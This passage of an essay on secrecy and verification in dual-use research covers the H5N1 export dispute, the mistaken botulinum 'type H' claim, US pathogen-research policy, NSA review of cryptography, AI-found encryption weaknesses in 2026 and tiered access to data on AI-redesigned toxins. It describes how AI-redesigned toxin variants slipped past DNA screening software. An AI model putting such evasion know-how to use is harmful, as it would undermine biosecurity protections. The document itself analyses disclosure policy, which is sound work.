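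European Union rules require export controls on applied research in the life sciences but not on fundamental research. Fouchier and his lawyers argued that his work was plainly fundamental. He first refused to apply for an export licence, then applied under protest. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and fines of $102,000. The government granted the licence in April 2012, about a month after the American board's vote.

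Erasmus went to court anyway, as a matter of principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to demand a licence. Under the ruling, Dutch scientists would need a licence to publish similar H5N1 studies, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reported that Fouchier was "stunned".

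Erasmus appealed, and in the summer of 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the decision. The judges held that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. The ruling removed the precedent but left open whether a scientist needs the government's permission to publish basic research. A court would probably settle the question only if another scientist were refused a licence, or published without one and risked prison.

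### The toxin with no known antitoxin

Botulism is a rare, often paralysing illness caused by botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins. Scientists had identified seven types of the toxin, labelled A to G, and each antitoxin works only against its own type.

In 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth type of botulinum toxin, supposedly the first new type in more than 40 years. They found it in a bacterium from an infant with botulism, who recovered. They concluded that no existing antitoxin worked against it and named it type H.

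In October of that year, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers that described the discovery but omitted the toxin's genetic sequence. David Relman, a microbiologist who wrote an accompanying editorial, argued that both the bacterium and the sequence would pose serious risks to public health until an antitoxin was ready, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There’s a New Breed of Botulism, And We Don’t Have a Cure*. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported that Relman and the journal's deputy editor, David Hooper, knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld findings for security reasons.

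Fouchier thought the Californians should have waited until they had an antitoxin and then published everything. "Why rush now?" he asked the health journalist Helen Branswell. Hooper replied that the discovery was important enough for other scientists to hear about immediately. The journal planned to publish the sequence once somebody had developed a type H antitoxin.

Stephen Arnon, who led the research, said his team had withheld the sequence after consulting the US government, according to Medical Xpress' *US researchers withhold data in botulism study* (2013). But in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014), a US health official, denied that the government's reviewers had recommended withholding it or set any conditions on publication. Both accounts could be true, since the team could have consulted officials and then made its own decision. Readers who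 took the consultation as an official endorsement would have been wrong.

The plan had a more serious flaw. The main finding, that no antitoxin worked, was also the reason for withholding the sequence, which could help to show if that finding was wrong. The journal would print the sequence once someone made a new antitoxin. But if the finding was false, nobody would need a new antitoxin, and the journal might never have had a reason to print the sequence.

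At least one specialist had early doubts. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) drew on 30 years of work on the bacterium to question what he called the "purported" new type. But a sceptic without the bacterium or the sequence could do little more than write to the journal.

### How the mistake came to light

Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and the University of Wisconsin eventually obtained the bacterium and examined the toxin themselves. They found that it was a variant of type A and that the existing type A antitoxin neutralised it. According to ScienceBlog, Susan Maslanka of the CDC said that "H" was therefore probably the wrong name, since scientists generally recognise a new type when existing antitoxins fail to neutralise it.

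In December 2014, 14 months after the original papers, Robert Tauxe of the CDC told NPR, "We don't think it poses a new, novel threat." Until then, according to the NPR story carried by KRCU (2014), nobody had been able to confirm the danger independently or work out how to protect the public if it was real.

The toxin was still deadly, and the CDC and Wisconsin team wanted further studies of its risks, but doctors already had a treatment for it. For more than a year, anyone who relied on the published papers would have believed that no available antitoxin could help a patient poisoned with it.

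Publishing the sequence would probably have sped up the correction, because other specialists could have seen the resemblance to type A and asked whether the Californians had tested the type A antitoxin properly. The sequence alone would not have shown whether the antitoxin worked, since testing that requires the toxin itself. The biggest problem for outside researchers was obtaining the bacterium, and very few laboratories could have handled it safely.

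The journal could have addressed this without disclosing anything more to the public by requiring a second laboratory to test the antitoxins before it printed the redacted papers. The California department consulted the CDC about publishing them, but advice on a paper is much less reliable than repeating its most important experiment. AlphaFold 3's referees had a similar problem when DeepMind withheld its code for commercial reasons. The Californians seem to have acted purely out of caution, but that did not make their result any easier to check.

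The Californians' mistake made the toxin sound more dangerous than it was, which could frighten people and waste money on an unnecessary antitoxin. An AI developer usually has more to gain from the opposite mistake, claiming that its model is safer than it is. If outsiders needed 14 months to correct that claim, people could be using the model the whole time.

### Flagging the risk before the work starts

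The bird flu dispute convinced the NSABB that it is too late to start looking for danger once a manuscript is finished. By then the virus exists, the researchers have told their colleagues about it, and only bad options remain. US policy has since moved the main decision to when scientists apply for funding.

| Policy | Who must flag risky work, and when | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Funding agencies, by reviewing current and proposed projects | A plan to reduce the risk; if that is not enough, voluntary redaction, classification or an end to funding |
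| 2024 | The researcher, when applying for money | Review by the researcher's institution and the funder, and by a government department for the most dangerous work |
| 2026 | The researcher, in a written statement before applying, which the institution must certify | Refusal of funding, or review by a single independent body |

The government issued the first of these policies on 28 March 2012, the day before the NSABB met to reconsider the flu papers. It covered seven kinds of experiment on a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. NIH found 785 projects that used something on the list and decided that 10 of them, about 1%, were "dual-use research of concern". Seven of the 10 involved flu. So agencies that apply such a policy well can concentrate on a few projects and leave the rest alone.

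Later policies gave universities more of the work, and in 2024 the government combined the rules into one policy with two categories. The first covered research on listed agents that somebody could directly misuse, and the second covered research likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. Researchers had to say in their funding proposals whether their work might fall into either category. Their institution then assessed the risks and benefits and drew up a plan to reduce the risks. Work in the second category also needed higher-level government approval before it could receive funding.

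This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to replace the 2024 policy and to suspend funding for potentially "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful. New rules were due within a few months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without any. Meanwhile NIH had paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

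### The 2026 policy

The United States Government (2026) issued its replacement on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. The replacement drops the list of pathogens and covers research on any pathogen, based on what the research could produce. Seven outcomes count as dangerous, including making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research that aims to produce, or is substantially likely to produce, one of these outcomes if it could also seriously harm society. That harm can include an information hazard, so in principle a project could lose its funding because of what people would learn from its results.

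Researchers must decide whether their project meets the definition before they apply for funding, and confirm their answer in writing. If the project might meet it, they and a committee at their institution must weigh the risks and benefits. An independent review body then advises the funder, normally within 90 days. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work raised no concern. A researcher or institution that deliberately makes a false statement can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years.

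Someone can therefore check the researcher's judgement in confidence, which nobody outside California could do for the botulinum claim when the papers came out. The public will see less. The review body must name its members and report its recommendations every year, but it must leave out anything that might compromise security or reveal business secrets.

Many scientists dislike the policy's wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who want tighter regulation fear the policy will make the rules less clear. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks it could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes its purpose is to scare people away from all research on infectious disease. But *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk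 Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), states that the policy is not meant to stop researchers from conducting or publishing basic research.

The paused tuberculosis projects suggest that the critics are at least partly right. Tuberculosis is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. A vague rule with a five-year penalty also gives cautious researchers a reason to avoid the whole subject, including work that would make people safer.

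The policy is much less strict about publication than about funding. A risk plan may require researchers to warn a journal before they submit a paper, and journal editors "could consider" reviewing such papers more strictly than usual. In 2012 the NSABB urgently requested a system for sharing sensitive details, but the policy does not create one. For a 2025 study of AI-designed toxins, the scientists arranged their own.

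The policy also has gaps. Institutions that take federal money must report risky work that others pay for, but the government would need a new law to stop privately funded research. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, such as designing new biological agents with software, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation on a US list of concern. It does cover proposals to make one of those agents in a laboratory. The White House plans to set up a group to monitor how AI is changing biology.

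The policy gives two deadlines for the detailed guidance that funding agencies must write. One passage allows 120 days (until 17 November 2026) and another allows 180 (until 16 January 2027). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements, which it had apparently not done by early December.

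## Cryptography, export controls and review by the US National Security Agency

Export law became a problem for the bird flu researchers because they had agreed to restrict who could read their papers. American cryptographers, who study how to protect messages and how to break that protection, had come into conflict with export law more than 30 years earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, also reviewed their work. It understood the work better than most journal referees did and had its own reasons for wanting some of it kept secret.

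### The 1977 letter

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles behind most modern encryption. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA conceded in an internal history that the two had worked without access to secret material, but that it regarded their technique as classified anyway.

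In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's articles and was about to hold a symposium. Meyer warned that publishing such work might break arms export rules, which covered cryptography. The letter gave only a home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone.

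Hellman had already tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid. He now asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Schwartz thought that publishing was legal and that a prosecution might fail on free speech grounds. Hellman recalled Schwartz saying that if it succeeded, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you".

Schwartz also recommended that Hellman's two students not present their own papers, because Stanford would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. At the symposium that October, Hellman gave the talks while the students stood on stage. The government did nothing, and the following year Justice Department lawyers advised that it would be unconstitutional to use the arms rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas about cryptography.

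It was too late to contain the subject anyway. In August 1977 *Scientific American* had described RSA, an encryption system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). About 7,000 people wrote to MIT to ask for the technical report describing it.

The government had more power over inventors who applied for patents. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the case of George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. When the university applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not explain why, how long the order would last or whether Davida could appeal. After protests, the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

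### Adleman's grant

In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, agreed to send the NSA grant proposals on cryptography for comment. The NSF kept the final decision and said it would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons.

A proposal can tell even an expert reader very little about what the research will produce. The NSA had approved an earlier application from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the NSA's internal history, the application's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Similarly vague wording can keep an ordinary grant committee, which has less expertise than the NSA, from noticing that an applicant lacks ideas.

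In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA believed that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and wanted both researchers to seek its funding instead. Adleman protested because he feared that the NSA would classify the work if it paid for it. The dispute reached the front page of the *New York Times* that August, as Landau recalled in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*.

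The NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980, but added a condition. If any of his results might need to be classified, Adleman had to tell the NSF immediately and give it up to 60 days to have them reviewed before he published. When the NSF offered Rivest similar terms, MIT objected to the wording and pointed out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts. Rivest received a grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

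The 60-day limit protected Adleman from an indefinite delay like the one Davida had faced. The arrangement also relied on Adleman to recognise a dangerous result, which made sense because he would be the first to see it.

### Voluntary review of papers

Inman had asked an internal panel how to control publication. The panel offered three options: do nothing, seek a new law or persuade researchers to cooperate. He seems to have first sought a law modelled on the one that protects nuclear secrets. The NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", which left him with persuasion.

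In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group of nine to find a compromise. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. None had sought a security clearance, so they had to take the NSA's concerns largely on trust.

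In 1981 they proposed a trial of voluntary review:

1. The NSA would consult the professional societies and announce which subjects it wanted to see papers on.
2. An author would send the NSA a paper at the same time as submitting it to a journal.
3. The NSA would promptly return the paper with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and explain them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
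5. The author and the journal could still ignore the advice and publish.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two. Wallerstein reports that it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the agency was probably seeing a substantial share. These figures don't measure how many authors refused to take part or avoided sensitive subjects.

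Davida, who had joined the group after his own experience with secrecy, was the only member to reject the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. The NSA had reservations too. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper would get out, since journal referees would read each manuscript while the agency was still deciding whether it was dangerous.

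The NSA continued to review papers for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. The system had suited a field of a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and an agency with the expertise to read everything they wrote, but it was much less suited to an industry that was putting encryption into ordinary commercial products.

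Inman said that foreigners took up the new cryptographic methods slowly, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it had predicted. He added that if he faced the same decision now, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to American companies.

The NSA also influenced which codes people used. In the 1970s it pressed IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, which banks would rely on, from 64 binary digits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each digit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-digit key was 256 times easier to find than a 64-digit one, and a 48-digit key would have been about 65,000 times easier. Inman said in 1979 that accusations of tampering were "totally false". The banks had no way to check this at the time, but declassified documents later showed that it was misleading at best.

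Export controls on encryption lasted longer than the voluntary reviews. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, he would need an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. Bernstein sued and won in two courts on free speech grounds, although the appeals court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government largely stopped requiring licences for publicly available encryption code in 2000, before the courts had settled the question.

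### When a conversation is an export

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department controls weapons and military technology under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Commerce Department controls civilian goods that also have military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. Most commercial encryption moved from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's in 1996.

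Both sets of rules control information as well as objects. The term in the arms rules is technical data, meaning information that someone needs to design, make, operate or repair a weapon. The Commerce Department's equivalent term is technology, which can be a blueprint, a formula, a manual or spoken advice. The arms rules do not cover general principles that universities commonly teach, so a lecture on the number theory behind encryption is not controlled, but instructions for building a military code machine probably are.

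Export controls can cover conversations inside the United States as well as documents sent abroad. If an engineer in Boston explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the next office, this legally counts as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a "deemed export". Permanent residents and people with asylum or refugee status don't count as foreign for this purpose. Officials have applied the idea even to open scientific meetings in the United States because foreigners might be in the audience, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

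People have gone to prison for violating export controls on research. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of illegally exporting technical data from a US Air Force project on drones. Roth had let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with the data, and had taken some of it on a trip to China. A judge sentenced him to four years.

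If officials applied these rules to all research, American universities could hardly function, because so many of their scientists are foreign. President Ronald Reagan addressed this problem in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to industrial development and research that its owners keep secret for commercial or security reasons.

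The directive says that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research of this kind, the government should classify it. This rule is fairly clear for scientists, since classified work carries formal markings and usually begins with a security clearance. NSDD-189 does not override statutes or cover research that a company pays for itself. But both sets of export rules contain a similar exemption. The Commerce Department's version can apply to companies, while the State Department's covers research at American universities.

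### How researchers lose the exemption

The exemption depends on researchers being free to publish, so they can lose it by signing a contract that limits that freedom, even if the science is the same.

| What the researcher accepts | Usual effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| The sponsor may briefly check a draft for its own confidential information or for patentable inventions | The exemption survives |
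| The sponsor may forbid publication | The researcher loses it |
| Only US citizens may work on the project or see the results | The researcher usually loses it |
| The researcher voluntarily submits the work to the US government before publication | Under the Commerce rules, the work qualifies once the researcher releases it as the review allows |

A university can easily lose the exemption by accident. A professor may accept a sponsor's right to approve papers, thinking of it as a courtesy, and then let a foreign student join the project as usual. If the work involves controlled technology, explaining it to the student may now require a licence. Much technology is not sensitive enough to need one, but without the exemption the university has to check each person and each kind of information.

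The exemption also doesn't cover controlled information that a sponsor supplies. A team could be free to publish its own findings but still need a licence to show the sponsor's designs to a foreign member. Other countries have similar rules, and Fouchier relied on the European exemption in the Dutch dispute over his bird flu paper.

### Showing an AI method to a foreign reviewer

Suppose a laboratory in California says that an unpublished training method makes its model more honest. It wants a foreign mathematician to check the claim in confidence. The laboratory doesn't intend to publish the method, so it can't call it fundamental research. It has to work through the ordinary rules:

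1. **Is the method on a control list?** Most general techniques for training language models are not. Technology for building tools that defeat encryption can be, and so can technology for some weapons and advanced chips.
2. **Where is the reviewer from?** The Commerce Department looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A Canadian will need a licence for far fewer things than a Chinese citizen, and an Iranian may need one even for technology that appears on no list. A Chinese citizen with a US green card needs none.
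3. **Who does the reviewer work for, and what will they do with the information?** The government restricts exports to particular organisations and for uses such as making weapons, even if the technology is otherwise uncontrolled.

The laboratory would probably need no licence to share the honesty method with a Canadian mathematician. If the method improved a model's ability to break codes, the laboratory would need legal advice. An exception lets American companies share much encryption technology with their own foreign staff, but it may not cover an outside reviewer.

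The law gives the laboratory an incentive to publish its method rather than disclose it in confidence. The Commerce rules generally don't cover information that anyone can read, so the laboratory could usually post the method on the internet without a licence. It might need one to show the same pages to a single foreign expert who had promised to keep them secret, because a confidentiality agreement protects a trade secret but does not satisfy export law. It would therefore be easier to organise referees under such agreements, or panels like the one Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for NeurIPS, if everyone involved were American, but that would exclude many of the people best able to judge the work.

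The United States briefly had a rule specifically for AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule exempted models that anyone could download. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

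After that, only the general export rules remained, and they do not cover published weights. A company that wants to send unpublished weights abroad still has to consider the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Using a model through a website is different because the customer receives answers rather than the weights. However, an answer containing controlled technology could raise the same export questions as a document containing it.

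### The findings of 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described in detail two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. Publishing the details was fairly safe because neither attack affected any system in use.

The NSA handled a later set of findings very differently. On 2 December it and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quoted the agencies' assurance that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two descriptions may be compatible, since an enemy can record a military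 message today and decode it years later. Officials did not explain the difference, however, and readers had no evidence to resolve it.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

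Different people therefore learned very different amounts.

| Audience | What they received |
|---|---|
| The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI | Private reports from the companies |
| Some technology companies, including the internet firm Cloudflare | Briefings |
| Everyone else | Confirmation that weaknesses exist, and advice to move to newer encryption |

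The advice was to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to it by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Because the move will be expensive, this commitment is stronger evidence than the statement alone that they take the problem seriously.

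So the public received a conclusion it could act on but not the method, as the American biosecurity board had wanted for bird flu. But replacing encryption is a very large job, and organisations need to know where to start. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the cybersecurity specialist Soghoian (2026) pointed out that even the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, had named no affected algorithm. Soghoian worried that panic would lead to rushed upgrades that broke important systems. Naming the algorithm would help organisations set priorities, but attackers would also learn where to look.

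### Who can check a secret attack

How easily an outsider can verify a codebreaking claim depends on the kind of attack. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about the July findings, explains that a complete attack is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A method that only makes an attack faster is harder to check. If the attack would still take too long to run, reviewers have to follow the mathematics. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what the researchers say it does.

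Researchers with a complete attack could even keep the code to themselves. A reviewer would create a new key, encrypt a message with it and ask them to read the message. Repeated success would show that the attack worked without revealing how. This test wouldn't work for an attack too slow to run, but earlier in 2026 Google found another way to support a claim about such an attack, when it withheld the circuits for a quantum attack.

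Anthropic and OpenAI have not given the public any such demonstration. The NSA is well qualified to check their findings, and an outright mistake is less likely because two competitors found weaknesses separately. Outsiders still can't tell whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, or how close either is to a practical attack. Soghoian understands that the people who know have had to promise secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. That discourages specialists who might correct an exaggerated claim, as Johnson tried to do with the botulinum toxin.

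### The reported pause

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The companies' joint statement two days later did not mention a pause.

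VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the government had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters article, cited two anonymous sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all stopped. One source said that Anthropic had been waiting since October.

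The NSA then pushed back against the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The agency probably did make the request, since three news organisations with their own sources describe it in much the same way. It is much less clear how binding the request was.

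Reuters also reported that the NSA had shown the companies proposed rules for future research. These rules would go well beyond the review that cryptographers accepted in 1981.

| | Voluntary review, 1981 | Rules reportedly proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Authors who choose to | AI companies; how widely is unclear |
| When the NSA sees the work | When the author submits it to a journal | Before others, if the finding is significant |
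| Security clearances | None | Required for sensitive work |
| If the researcher disagrees | Appeal to a committee, or publish anyway | Unknown |

An NSA "first look" would address the agency's old worry about a major paper reaching referees too early. The clearances would be a bigger change, because foreign citizens generally can't get them. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, so that they could no longer read it. Even without new rules, the companies would have trouble calling these findings fundamental research after agreeing to withhold them, so they would need to think carefully before showing them to foreign experts outside the company.

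### Careful disclosure without slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) bases this objection on the difference between delaying the publication of a dangerous result and delaying its discovery. Goldwasser supports delaying publication, particularly when people need time to repair their systems, and welcomes closer cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers.

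Goldwasser argues against slowing discovery because people trust a code when experts have tried hard to break it and failed. If the experts stop trying, the weaknesses remain and the trust becomes less justified. No one can assume, either, that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which may be a commercial interest in the subject. The argument doesn't depend on that interest, though, and the companies' own account supports the argument, because if two laboratories separately found weaknesses within months, a third could too.

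The best reply is that a discovery can leak even if nobody publishes it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work. A pause limits how much there is to steal, which careful publication does not. But a pause uses up time that defenders need. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead.

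Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that deciding "who sees what when" in this field was rightly the government's job. Elected governments have a better claim to that decision than private companies do. But the NSA would be both the reviewer and a potential user of what it reviewed, since a weakness that endangers American banks may also let the agency read foreign messages. The government has a formal process for deciding when to reveal such flaws, but Soghoian doubts that it weighs secrecy and public safety fairly.

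To its credit, the NSA issued its public warning in this case sooner than even the companies had expected. Soghoian would still prefer NIST to speak for the government, and would brief independent cryptographers and let them discuss publicly what they learned. They could say which systems to replace first without explaining how to attack them. The 1981 group worked without clearances and had to take the need for secrecy on trust, while the people who know about the new findings can apparently see more but say almost nothing.

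## Tiered access: the 2025 study of AI-designed toxins

Researchers at Microsoft and partner organisations published a study of AI-designed toxins in *Science* in October 2025, with some parts withheld. Biologists can apply for those parts, and a non-profit vets every applicant. Independent cryptographers have no similar public way to apply for the details of the 2026 codebreaking findings.

### The weakness and the fix

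Laboratories often order DNA from specialist manufacturers, many of which use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether four such programs would recognise harmful proteins redesigned by AI. The team generated more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and the programs did not catch them consistently.

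The team and the software's makers then updated the programs. On average, the new versions flagged about 97% of the variants that the team thought most likely to work, so about 3% still got through.

The team worked entirely on computers and predicted which variants would still be harmful rather than making them, so the 97% figure depends on how accurate those predictions are. A sceptic would want to see the variants, the predictions and each program's results, all of which would also be useful to an attacker.

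### Ten months of confidential work

The project began in late 2023, when Microsoft researchers were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that they borrowed their approach from computer security, where researchers usually keep a newly found flaw secret until a fix is ready. A small group at the workshop learned of the problem first. For the next 10 months, the team worked confidentially with DNA manufacturers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers.

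The manufacturers took part through an industry consortium of more than 40 companies, according to the National Academies. The team posted a preliminary paper in December 2024. *Science* published the full study in October 2025, when the update was already in wide use.

The team told the people who could fix the problem and had a clear condition for ending the secrecy. This condition was sounder than the botulinum journal's plan to wait for a new antitoxin, because manufacturers could install the update and check whether it worked.

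Microsoft also consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Tiered access was a compromise between those who wanted to release everything, so that others could repeat the work and build on it, and those who wanted to hold back more.

### How a researcher gets the rest

The paper reports the weakness and how much the update helped, but leaves out the sensitive data and code. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes what is almost certainly the same material, but doesn't name the organisation that holds it. The material includes the redesigned sequences, estimates of which ones would work, records of what the screening programs caught and missed, and the code.

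The holder is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit launched in 2024. IBBIS also makes free screening software, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The scheme works like this:

1. Microsoft and IBBIS divide the data and code into several tiers by how much harm they could do. The lowest contains low-risk summaries, followed by sensitive technical data and then critical software.
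2. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, their employer and what they plan to do with the material.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts checks that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
4. An approved researcher signs an agreement tailored to the request, which includes a promise not to disclose the material.
5. IBBIS gives the researcher the material.

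Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and vetting indefinitely. It did not announce the amount, but it need not be huge. If storage and vetting cost $50,000 a year and the fund could safely spend 4% of its value annually, $1.25 million would be enough. An endowment also protects IBBIS better than a yearly grant would, since Microsoft can't threaten to stop paying if it dislikes a decision.

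IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides. In its account, Microsoft doesn't explain who would decide this or on what evidence. Without a test or a review date, material will probably stay secret too long, because people would blame IBBIS for releasing it too early but hardly anyone would notice a delay.

Microsoft thanked three editors at *Science*, including the editor in chief, Holden Thorp, for accepting the arrangement, which it believes was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The editors therefore knew what the public version would omit, but Microsoft does not say whether they or the referees examined the withheld data and code. This matters a lot to anyone relying on the 97% figure, because an examination by the referees would mean that independent experts had at least looked at the evidence. Otherwise, the referees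 were in much the same position as those of AlphaFold 3.

### Is anyone using it?

Nobody seems to have published how many requests IBBIS has received, granted or refused. Three requests in a year would suggest that almost nobody was checking the study, and 200 without a refusal would suggest that the committee approved everyone. IBBIS could publish yearly totals, with general reasons for any refusals, without endangering anyone.

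*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a 2026 follow-up, reused 5,505 of the original sequences. It also withheld its own supplementary data and directed requests to IBBIS, so the same scheme can serve more than one paper. But the original team wrote the follow-up, so it isn't evidence that outsiders can get the material.

IBBIS got its scheme running, whereas American officials abandoned a similar plan for the bird flu papers in 2012. IBBIS had an easier task because the toxin data are useful mainly to people who write or test screening software, many of whom had already helped with the update.

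Even so, the organisation in Carter and Butchello's account expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to pay legal fees for drafting agreements and dealing with export controls. An academic laboratory with one dangerous dataset could rarely afford this, and most won't have a sponsor like Microsoft to pay for it.

### The gatekeeper

IBBIS is independent of Microsoft, but Tessa Alexanian, the paper's second author, works there. A scientist who suspects that the paper is wrong therefore has to ask an organisation that helped write it for the evidence. IBBIS also makes screening software, so it has an interest in how people judge such software. The scheme would be more credible if an outside body heard appeals, though none of this suggests that IBBIS would refuse a critic.

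The alternative is often worse, because the developer does the vetting. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* invites scientists to apply to Biohub itself to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform, and says a review may take up to 30 days. A developer that controls access to its own work can turn away competitors and critics, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it had.

IBBIS, like any gatekeeper, will make mistakes. If it approves the wrong person, it can't get the information back, and a confidentiality agreement mostly deters people who have a career or money to lose. If it turns down a good scientist, the public may never hear about the error that scientist would have found. Even an approved critic might struggle to show others why the study was wrong without revealing material they had promised to keep secret.

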